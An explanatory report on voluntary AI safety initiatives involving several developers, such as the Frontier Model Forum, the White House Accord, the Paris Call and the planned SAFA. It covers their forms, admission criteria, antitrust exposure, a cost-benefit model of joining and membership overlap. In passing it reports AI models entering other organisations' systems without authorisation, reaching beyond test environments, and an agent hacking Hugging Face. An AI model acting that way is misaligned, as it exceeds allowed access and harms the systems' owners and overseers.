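# Who joins AI safety initiatives run by several developers, and how those initiatives are governed

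## What these initiatives are and what forms they take

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete for customers, researchers, computing power and investment, but since 2016 they have also founded joint safety bodies and signed joint safety pledges. A multi-developer initiative is a voluntary safety body, pledge or alliance in which two or more competing AI developers take part. These initiatives range from a one-page statement that the heads of six companies signed at the White House to a non-profit with staff, fees and a research fund. The definition excludes legal duties, which are not voluntary, and a single company's own safety policy.

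These initiatives are voluntary, so they cover only the companies that choose to join. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine AI companies signed a declaration known as the Paris Call, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

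### Why competitors act together

Outsiders find it hard to tell one developer's safety practice from another's, so an accident at one company can reduce trust in all of them. In 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. All three companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026 on internal controls and outside audits. The signatories stated that every company should develop its technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The timing is better evidence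 than this wording that concern about trust led the companies to sign, because a company would sign such a statement whatever its reasons.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that four large developers founded in 2023, exists partly to pool information about dangers that affect every developer but that each company sees only in part. The FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes an agreement to exchange information that its member firms signed in March 2025. The exchange covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. By April 2026, three members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were also sharing information through the FMF to detect adversarial distillation, the practice of extracting a rival's model outputs to improve one's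 own system, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Adversarial distillation is at least as much a commercial threat as a safety one, so a safety body can evidently serve both interests.

The Open Secure AI Alliance was also a response to a shared threat. Nvidia, Microsoft and others launched it in July 2026 to build and share open-source security tools, days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Raj, *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*).

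Regulation gives developers another reason to act jointly. Companies that agree on a standard early can give legislators a draft, or may persuade them that no law is necessary. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these a company wants. The Accord's signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn their steps into law. President Trump, who signed with them, called for "tremendous self-regulation", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

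The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) doesn't fit either reading neatly. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, and turned to creating their own after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 (2026), relaying the original report in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, writes that the White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further. On that account, the companies were filling a gap they had asked the government to fill. A person who had worked with the FMF was more critical, remarking that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new institution.

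Developers also fear losing ground to less cautious rivals. A developer that holds back a model for further tests may lose sales to one that doesn't, and if the rival's model carries the same risk, the delay makes nobody much safer. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a three-part plan for slowing the industry down. He committed Anthropic to carrying out only the first part on its own, by giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination and held that each company should answer for its own products. His refusal matters because an agreement to be careful protects its members from being undercut only if their strongest rivals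 join.

Companies left out of this kind of coordination have an obvious reason to criticize it. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a post quoted by The Straits Times in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wrote that the dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Cohere had signed a joint pledge at Seoul in 2024 and signed the Paris Call eight weeks after the post, so Gomez was hardly objecting to joint action itself. But an agreement that protects careful companies from a loss may also shield established companies from competition.

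### Five forms

Initiatives differ in who admits companies, who pays, and what members must do. The table describes each form and gives one current example.

| Form | Who decides on entry | Who pays | What a member is bound to do | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Largely the company itself, once a convener has opened the list | Each signatory meets its own costs | Keep the promises in the text, with no penalty for failure | The Paris Call, in the text that Government.nl published |
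| Member-funded forum | The forum, against criteria of its own | Member firms, through fees | Pay, attend and contribute expertise | The Frontier Model Forum |
| Open technical alliance | The founding companies, though outsiders can use the tools without joining | Contributors, chiefly in code and staff time | Little beyond contributing to shared tools | The Open Secure AI Alliance, whose launch Raj reported |
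| Government-convened consortium | The government, through its invitations | The government pays for the meetings and companies for their own work | Take part in a programme that officials follow up | The Accord, a borderline case, whose terms NDTV Profit described |
| Self-regulatory organisation | The organisation, under its own rules | The industry | Follow the organisation's standards or face penalties | SAFA, still a plan when Stan described it |

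A pledge is the easiest form to join and attracts the widest range of signatories. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for how they would measure their models' risks. They included Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The British government later added more organisations to the list on its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

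The promises in a single pledge can vary considerably in strength. In the Paris Call, the developers promised to support independent evaluation of their models only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company could arguably comply without changing anything. The promise on shutdown is firmer, since each developer is to have mechanisms that can halt a model within its control, including during training and internal use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA nonetheless judged that the Call lacks force.

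At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The pledge gave the institute no way to make them act sooner, though the delay was not a refusal.

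A forum requires more of its members, both when they join and afterwards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, applicants to the FMF must show that they can build or deploy advanced models and have a record of safety work, and they must commit to at least three years of financial support. The FMF's operating revenue was small by industry standards, at $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. A separate $12 million AI Safety Fund, financed by the four founders and several philanthropic donors, makes grants to outside researchers.

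Member firms also supply the board of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Its annual report for 2024–2025 lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its membership page names the same six companies, so every member firm had a seat. The FMF does not lobby. It works through briefs on good practice, technical reports, grants and information sharing, and it could influence law only through the standards it helps to develop.

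An open technical alliance offers a product that anyone can use, and its membership can extend far beyond AI developers. The 37 founding members of the Open Secure AI Alliance include a bank, a food-delivery company and several security firms, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A company can join more than one form of initiative, choosing a different one for each purpose. Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the FMF, and it also signed the Paris Call.

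Pledges and government-convened consortia overlap, since governments convene most pledges too. In a consortium, though, officials keep the companies working after they sign. The Accord began as a pledge with no penalties. On 3 December 2026, administration officials met the signatories again and agreed dates with them for hiring auditors and setting up board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This makes the Accord somewhat more like a consortium, though participation remains voluntary.

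A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and can penalise them, often under a public regulator. The three companies behind SAFA modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, but they had not settled what enforcement powers it would have. Without such powers, SAFA would be closer to a second member-funded forum.

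### A short chronology

Half of the dates below fall after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which Nvidia cited when it launched its alliance. The break-in was one of several pressures behind the later initiatives.

- 2016: Technology companies found the Partnership on AI, which brings them together with researchers and civil-society groups.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the FMF, in a joint announcement that Anthropic (2023) published. Amazon and Meta join later.
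- December 2023: Meta and IBM launch the AI Alliance. None of the FMF's founders is in it, an absence that gave ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* its title.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- March 2025: The FMF's members sign their agreement to exchange information.
- 27 July 2026: Nvidia and its partners launch the Open Secure AI Alliance.
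- 24 September 2026: The plan for SAFA becomes public through The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The three companies hope to open it by early 2027.
- 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia sign the Accord.
- 9 November 2026: Governments and companies sign the Paris Call.
- 3 December 2026: The Accord's signatories agree to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for a first review by their board committees by 31 January 2027.

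### Four terms

A founding member is an organisation that belongs to an initiative when its charter, scope and first projects are decided. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its founding companies would establish its charter, governance and funding in the months after the launch. Amazon and Meta joined after the founders had reserved these decisions for themselves.

An initiative's agenda is the set of risks, projects and outputs it spends money and staff time on. The FMF's four workstreams cover biological risk, cyber risk, the security of the models themselves, and the frameworks companies use to manage severe risks. None covers the effect of AI on employment, for example.

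An incumbent is a firm already established in the market when an initiative is formed, so even a young company can be one. Anthropic, for example, was founded in 2021 but is an incumbent in relation to SAFA.

"Frontier model" has the least stable meaning of the four terms. When the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) began, its founders used the term for models under development that would exceed the capabilities of existing ones, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). For membership, the FMF now counts any general-purpose model that outperforms, on common benchmarks or tests of dangerous capability, all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months.

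Suppose the best model that is at least 12 months old scores 60 on some test and the newest leader scores 80. A company whose model scores 65 has a frontier model under the FMF's definition, even though that model is well behind the leader. The FMF chose this wider definition to bring in more organisations that could contribute. The threshold rises without a vote as stronger models reach 12 months.

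Setting up, joining or judging an initiative involves several practical tasks. The organisers write the admission rule, predict which developers will join under it, and check the founding group for bias. They trace how the early members shape the agenda and choose how tightly to bind members together. They then monitor members, penalise those that fall short and let unwilling members leave. Finally, they measure whether members behave better than other firms and whether joining contributed to any difference.

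## Deciding who may join

An admission rule is the written or unwritten test an organisation must pass to become a member or signatory. The right test depends on what the members will do together. Companies that exchange details of unfixed weaknesses need a small group of trusted partners, whereas a public promise becomes more influential as more companies sign it. Organisers can test an applicant's capability or safety record, charge a fee, send invitations, or let any willing company sign.

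### What each test lets in and keeps out

A capability test limits membership to companies that can build or run the most advanced models. These companies usually notice new dangers in their systems before outsiders do. The test excludes small developers, university groups and auditors, however much they know about safety, and it tends to favour incumbents. These drawbacks may be acceptable for an information exchange, because a company without a comparable model has less to report.

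Testing an applicant's safety record guards against adverse selection, the tendency of a weakly policed scheme to attract firms with poor records that want to benefit from its reputation. But it also excludes careless developers, whose conduct has the most room to improve. Organisers can check published documents far more easily than daily practice, so the test may favour companies with large policy departments.

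An initiative that selects members by charging a fee admits any organisation willing to pay. The fee raises money for staff and discourages applicants with only a passing interest, but paying it does not show how an applicant handles risk. A single high fee would exclude start-ups and charities, so some bodies scale their fees by headcount.

A convener that invites members can quickly assemble a group of partners it already trusts, but the companies left out have no published standard they can meet to join. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's consortium for finding security flaws in critical infrastructure, selects its members by invitation. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, members get exclusive access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic has described as far more capable than any public system.

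Under open signature, a company can join an initiative simply by accepting its text. Zhipu.ai of China signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as did Amazon and Meta (Besley, 2024, *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes*). Open signature can bring together companies from different countries that would be awkward to include in a body with confidential meetings. It excludes only companies that are unwilling to sign, so a company with a poor record can still join.

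### The FMF's criteria, clause by clause

To join the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an applicant must pass a capability test and a safety-record test and pay a fee. The FMF's founders published a shorter version of these criteria when they jointly announced its launch in July 2023. Since then, the FMF has loosened the capability test and made the safety-record and fee requirements more specific.

In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) required applicants to "develop and deploy" frontier models. Its current criteria require evidence that an applicant has the expertise and resources to develop *or* deploy them at scale, which lets in a company that runs other developers' models. A company's ability can also count before it has a finished product. When Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the FMF stated that they had to show they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models. The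 founders' definition of a frontier model, read literally, was so narrow that hardly any company could meet it at a given moment. The FMF has since replaced it with the wider 12-month test in *Our mission*.

The founders required members to show a "strong commitment" to safety through technical and institutional approaches. The current criteria replace that phrase with three duties. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose public-safety and societal risks, and must publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating them. Anyone can check whether a company has done this, but the clause sets no standard for the guidelines' quality.

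A member must also show that it assesses its models throughout their lifecycle, and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". Because the requirement says "may", a company that has never held back a model can comply by producing a procedure that gives someone the power to do so. A record of real delays would be better evidence. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and slowed its wider development after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The pause mainly affected training rather than deployment, but it is still stronger evidence than a written policy.

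The remaining safety duty is to support research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effect on society. The clause sets no minimum amount of support, so a modest programme might satisfy it.

The third criterion is contribution. The founders wanted members willing to take part in joint initiatives and support the FMF's development. Members must now commit to its workshops and activities and to at least three years of financial support. If fees supplied all of the FMF's $3 million operating revenue in its 2025 financial year, the six members paid about $500,000 each on average. A large developer can easily afford that, but a small one with a strong model might struggle. The three-year term discourages companies from joining for the sake of one announcement, but it doesn't commit them to keeping their safety reviews in place.

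The criteria don't specify who decides on applications. An applicant contacts the FMF and supplies its evidence. A board of members' representatives oversees the FMF, so the board probably decides on applications or can at least block them. If so, established developers help decide whether their competitors may join. The criteria also set no date for reassessing members. Because they describe what "member firms" must show, the FMF could plausibly apply them to a member whose safety work had lapsed, but they include no procedure for doing so.

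The Frontier Model Forum probably still has only the six member companies represented in its *Annual Report* for 2024–2025. In September 2026, the list of announcements on its website showed no new member after Amazon and Meta, though a company could have left without an announcement.

### Three applicants

The following applicants are hypothetical, and the board could read the clauses more strictly or more generously than this.

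A developer that has one of the world's best models but has published almost nothing about safety would easily pass the capability test and could afford the fee. It still wouldn't qualify, because the documentation clause requires published guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risk. The company could write these in a few weeks to meet the requirement, possibly well before it changed its practices. It would then have to show a working review process, and the board would have to decide whether a new procedure with no history counts as evidence.

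Suppose a developer based outside the United States applies, and its models are open-weight, meaning that others can download the parameters and run the models. The criteria mention neither nationality nor open weights, and Meta presented its own entry as support for a "safer and open AI ecosystem". The applicant's eligibility would therefore depend on the capability clause. A developer whose models trail the leader's by nine months should qualify, since its newest model would still outperform every model that has been in wide use for a year or more. A developer that trails by 18 months would not qualify unless the board accepted that it was building toward a frontier model.

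An open-weight developer can delay a release, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Since the review clause reads "delay *or* suspension", a serious review before release should be enough to satisfy it.

Even if a Chinese applicant met every written requirement, members might hesitate to share secrets with it. Three members already share information through the FMF to combat the copying of their models in China, and Holland & Knight lists export controls among the legal risks for developers that coordinate.

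A chipmaker that only designs and sells processors does not meet the capability clause, because it neither develops nor deploys models. Its influence over the supply of computing power does not count, even if developers train every frontier model on its processors. The chipmaker could qualify by running frontier models at scale on a cloud service, or by training a general-purpose model that passes the 12-month test.

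### Where payment buys a seat

Chipmakers were able to join the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project that publishes open-source guidance on securing AI systems. Nvidia and Intel were among its founding Premier Sponsors (Coalition for Secure AI, 2024). Five of the FMF's six members, all except Meta, were also founding sponsors, as was Cohere, whose chief executive later accused the leading laboratories of forming a cartel. CoSAI's *Join Us* page lists prices but no requirement for capability or safety record.

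MLCommons, a consortium with more than 125 members that builds AI benchmarks, likewise offers membership "on a non-discriminatory basis" (*Get Involved*). The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, goes furthest in selling membership tiers. The table gives CoSAI's prices as of August 2026 and MLCommons' prices as of October 2025.

| Body | Price for a large company | Price for a small company | What payment buys |
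|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | $70,000 a year as a Premier Sponsor, or $31,500 as a General Sponsor with 2,000 or more employees | $2,600 a year with fewer than 10 employees | A vote on the governing board; Premier Sponsors also choose a member of the technical committee |
| MLCommons | $90,000 a year plus $90,000 on joining, with 500 or more employees | $18,000 a year plus $18,000 on joining, with 10 to 499 employees | Voting rights and the right to submit benchmark results |
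| Agentic AI Foundation | $350,000 or $370,000 for Platinum membership, which has eight places | $5,000 or $10,000 for Silver membership, with under 100 employees | Full voting rights on key decisions for Platinum members |

Under the *Open Project Rules* of OASIS, the standards organisation that hosts the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), each sponsor may appoint one voting member to the governing board. A company that pays $2,600 therefore has the same vote as one that pays $70,000. Representation on the technical steering committee is less equal. According to CoSAI's *TSC WS GOVERNANCE* file, Premier and Founding Sponsors choose their own representatives, while the governing board fills the few seats for non-sponsors, at most one for each workstream. Developers who don't pay can still contribute to the technical work.

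Voting members of MLCommons can stand for its board and elect it, according to its *Join Our Community* page. Academics can vote without paying, but non-profits and governments pay the same rates as companies of their size and get no vote, so the rule favours industry over most public bodies. The fees have also risen. In November 2024, a large company paid $75,000 a year plus an equal initiation fee, according to an older version of that page. Outsiders who only want to help measure risk lose little, because the working group on AI risk and reliability doesn't require membership.

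"Non-discriminatory" access has a limit at MLCommons too. Organisations on the trade-restriction lists of the US Bureau of Industry and Security may join, but can take part only in open initiatives. MLCommons also verifies each member's headcount every year, because the fee depends on it. The FMF's published criteria include no routine re-check, though the one at MLCommons does not cover safety.

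Admitting any company that pays brings in chipmakers, security firms and customers, and the organisers don't have to judge each applicant. But this rule can't keep out a company with a bad safety record. That hardly matters if the initiative writes open guidance, since anyone can inspect the result, though it would matter more if membership gave companies a reputation for safety.

### When admission or agreement becomes a legal risk

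Competition law treats a company's independent decisions differently from agreements among rivals. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits combinations in restraint of trade. A developer can delay its own model for as long as it likes, but if it arranges the same delay with three competitors, a court might consider the agreement an unlawful restriction of output.

Refusing membership to a rival isn't automatically illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a case about a purchasing cooperative that had expelled a member, the US Supreme Court declined to presume harm to competition unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. By that reasoning, excluding a rival from a workshop carries little legal risk, much less than excluding it from a body whose certificate customers demand or whose members alone can use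 an important model. According to aicentral, an April 2026 analysis in ProMarket argued that Project Glasswing could violate Section 1, and noted that AI firms have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access to models.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) could raise the same problem on a larger scale. 李 reports that its standards would determine which models need evaluation, but its founders had not settled who could become a member. They did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many open-source developers. If the standards later covered their models, these developers might have to follow rules they had no part in writing. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA would become a barrier to entry. Published criteria, open consultation and written reasons for each refusal would probably reduce its legal risk.

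Under antitrust law, agreeing on a technical standard is usually safer than agreeing on who may sell or when. But a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether a competitor's model can pass it. In the United States, a successful antitrust plaintiff can normally recover three times its loss, but the National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits what plaintiffs can recover from joint research and standards ventures that notify the authorities. MLCommons uses the Act, and according to a Department of Justice notice, it reported membership changes to the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on 29 January 2026. The Act doesn't make an otherwise unlawful agreement lawful, and the law firm Holland & Knight considers it only partial protection for agreements on pace.

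The antitrust risk is greatest when developers coordinate on the pace of development. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and that subscribers could get less for their money, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. Their evidence includes Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace and the supportive replies that leaders of the other three companies posted the same day. The plaintiffs will have to show that these replies amounted to an agreement, because a shared opinion isn't enough by itself. They don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

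Competition lawyers disagree about how a court should view such an agreement. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge argues that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes his view that the laboratories should have stressed shared safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, replies that preventing a catastrophe increases output. He would protect such agreements as ancillary restraints, which are limits that serve a larger legitimate collaboration.

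The two positions are closer in practice than they appear. Both allow an agreement that every member will complete certain tests before release, however long the tests take. An agreement that nobody will release a stronger model before June is much harder to defend as a by-product of safety work.

No European competition authority is known to have issued a statement in 2025 or 2026 on safety agreements between AI developers. In the nearest precedent, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the US antitrust division, sees a similar danger for AI companies if they agree with each other not to deploy safety measures. A joint standard is therefore safer as a minimum that any member may exceed than as a ceiling.

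American authorities have given developers little guidance on working with competitors. In December 2024 the Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on such collaboration. Those guidelines had described when companies could cooperate without much fear of enforcement. The Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, complained that the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", but the agencies had issued no replacement by July, according to aicentral. ICLE's submission to the inquiry recommended a 25 per cent market-share threshold for research collaborations. If that protected only groups below the threshold, it would be of little use to an initiative founded by the market leaders.

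Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The French developer Mistral has accused some incumbents of using the moment to consolidate their position. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to debate whether existing law already allows genuine safety cooperation.

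*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July 2026 would exempt the sharing of threat information. This narrow exemption might cover much of the information that FMF members already exchange, but it would not protect companies that agree to slow down or a body that shuts out a rival.

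## Predicting who will join and who will stay out

An admission rule determines which companies may join an initiative, but eligible companies can still decline. A company has reason to join if the benefits of membership outweigh the fee, the burden of compliance and the expected penalty for breach. Those benefits include public standing and, in some initiatives, private advantages such as access to other members' information.

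A company joins if B > F + C + pL, where B is the benefit, F is the fee and C is what the company spends on following the rules. L is the loss it would suffer if caught breaking them, and p is the chance of being caught, so pL is the expected penalty. Each company therefore compares three results. Staying out yields zero. Joining and following every rule yields B − F − C, because the company risks no penalty. Joining and ignoring every rule yields B − F − pL, because the company spends nothing on compliance.

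### Why companies pay for a label

In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski explain voluntary programmes as clubs. Their main case is ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that companies adopt by choice. A company that pollutes less than the law allows bears the cost alone, while its competitors' customers also benefit from the cleaner air. Outsiders may never notice or believe what the company did. A programme solves this problem by giving members a recognised name that non-members can't use. Economists call such a benefit a club good because the club can exclude outsiders from it and one member's use leaves plenty for the others.

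Organisers of a club have to decide how strict its standards are and how to enforce them. Stricter standards make the label more credible but discourage companies from joining. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash rank programmes by their enforcement. The weakest require only outside audits, stronger ones also publish the results, and the strongest add penalties. They class ISO 14001 as weak. A pledge without audits, such as the Seoul commitments, would rank below all of these.

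The information exchange at the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a club good, because a developer outside the forum can't count on hearing about a newly found weakness. Some of that information has commercial value. US officials estimate that unauthorised copying of models costs American laboratories billions of dollars in annual profit, according to an anonymous source cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. If sharing information prevented one per cent of that loss, the laboratories would save tens of millions of dollars a year, far more than they pay in fees.

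Outsiders can use the Open Secure AI Alliance's tools without joining, so its members must expect some other benefit, such as publicity or a say in what the alliance builds.

### A worked example

Suppose an initiative charges a fee of 2 units of money. A careful company would gain only 3 from the label because its customers already trust it, and would spend 1 on compliance because it already does most of what the rules require. A lax company would gain 10 because it has a poor reputation to repair, but it would spend 12 to comply.

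| Company and choice | Benefit of the label | Fee | Compliance | Expected penalty | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company complies | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lax company ignores the rules, and nobody checks | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Lax company ignores the rules, with a 50% chance of detection and a loss of 20 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| Lax company complies | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0 | −4 |

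The careful company is indifferent between joining and staying out. If nobody checks, the lax company joins, ignores the rules and gains 8. If it has a 50 per cent chance of being caught and losing 20, it would lose 2 on average by ignoring the rules and 4 by complying, so it stays out.

In this example, joining and ignoring the rules stops being profitable for the lax company once the chance of detection passes 40 per cent. Better checks alone would keep it out but wouldn't make it comply, because compliance would still leave it 4 worse off. For the company to join and comply, the label would have to be worth more than 14 to it and the chance of detection would have to exceed 60 per cent. If the label were worth 15 and the chance of detection stayed at 50 per cent, the company would gain 1 by complying and 3 by joining and ignoring the rules. Organisers who make a label more prestigious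 without improving their checks can therefore attract more companies that break their promises.

### From the example to adverse selection

A weakly policed scheme can also lose its careful members. Outsiders know only that a company is a member, so a scandal at one member makes the label less valuable to all. Suppose scandals halve the label's value. The careful company now gains 1.5 and pays 3 for the fee and compliance, so it leaves. The lax company gains 5, pays the fee of 2 and stays. The remaining members behave worse on average, which reduces the label's value further. This is adverse selection. The economist George Akerlof described a similar process in the used-car market in 1970, where buyers who can't identify good cars offer too little for the owners of good cars to sell.

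The argument assumes that the lax company gains more from the label than the careful one. This is plausible if customers believe the label, but they might dismiss it when a company with a bad record displays it, and that company would then gain little by joining. Customers might also value the label most when it confirms a good record, in which case the careful company would gain more.

The example also assumes that the careful company keeps its promises. If nobody checked, it too could save 1 by ignoring the rules. The example includes no penalty for the lax company if a breach goes undetected, although its staff might object or leave. It fixes each company's figures in advance, whereas a real developer would consider which rivals had joined. If a strong competitor's signature raised the value of the label from 3 to 4, the careful company would no longer be indifferent and would join.

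The example also assumes that a company loses nothing by staying out, which is probably the least realistic assumption for AI developers. A company that refuses a president's invitation may damage its relations with the government. If the lax company would lose 3 by refusing, it would rather join and ignore the rules, at a loss of 2, than stay out or comply at a loss of 4, even with a 50 per cent chance of detection. Political pressure can therefore bring in insincere members that good checks would otherwise keep out.

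On these assumptions, a pledge with no fee and no penalty should attract every eligible company, because signing brings some good publicity. The Paris Call is close to such a pledge, but Google and Meta did not sign it. They may have seen little value in the label, or expected costs that the text doesn't state, such as those of future regulation. In the Canadian government's version of the text, signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities establish or recognise. A company can't know what that will cost until the authorities have chosen the standards.

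### Who belongs to what

The available membership lists have different dates, and some may have changed since. The Frontier Model Forum's list of its six members dates from June 2025. Raj lists the alliance's 37 founding members as of July 2026. For the Accord, the table uses the six companies that, according to CNA, officials met on 3 December 2026. The White House named SpaceX among them, while reports from September named xAI. SpaceX acquired xAI earlier that year, so the table treats them as one company.

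Official accounts of the Paris Call differ. The Dutch government's version, cited in the introduction, lists nine governments and nine companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, as does Stanciuc. The Canadian page describes its list as open to new endorsements. The text of the call also varies slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version doesn't. The table uses the ten companies on the Canadian list: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

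The Seoul column shows which companies in the table were among the sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. The other four were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung, and the American start-up Inflection AI. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In August 2025, the European Commission listed 26 companies that had signed the whole code, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter.

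The table includes every company that appears in at least two columns, plus Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories.

| Company | FMF (June 2025) | Seoul (May 2024) | EU code (August 2025) | Alliance (July 2026) | Accord (December 2026) | Paris Call (9 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
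| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Domyn | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| IBM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
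| Nvidia | No | Joined later | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ServiceNow | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | No | Yes | One chapter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhipu.ai | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

No company belongs to all six. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each belong to five, and Microsoft is the only FMF member in the alliance.

### How far the memberships overlap

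Overlap is the number of companies that belong to both initiatives divided by the number that belong to at least one. The FMF and the Accord have six members each and share four: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight companies belong to at least one, so the overlap is 50 per cent.

| Pair of initiatives | Shared members | All members | Overlap | Shared members as part of the smaller list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
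| FMF and Accord | 4 | 8 | 50% | 4 of 6 |
| FMF and Seoul commitments | 6 | 16 | 38% | 6 of 6 |
| FMF and Paris Call | 3 | 13 | 23% | 3 of 6 |
| FMF and EU code | 5 | 27 | 19% | 5 of 6 |
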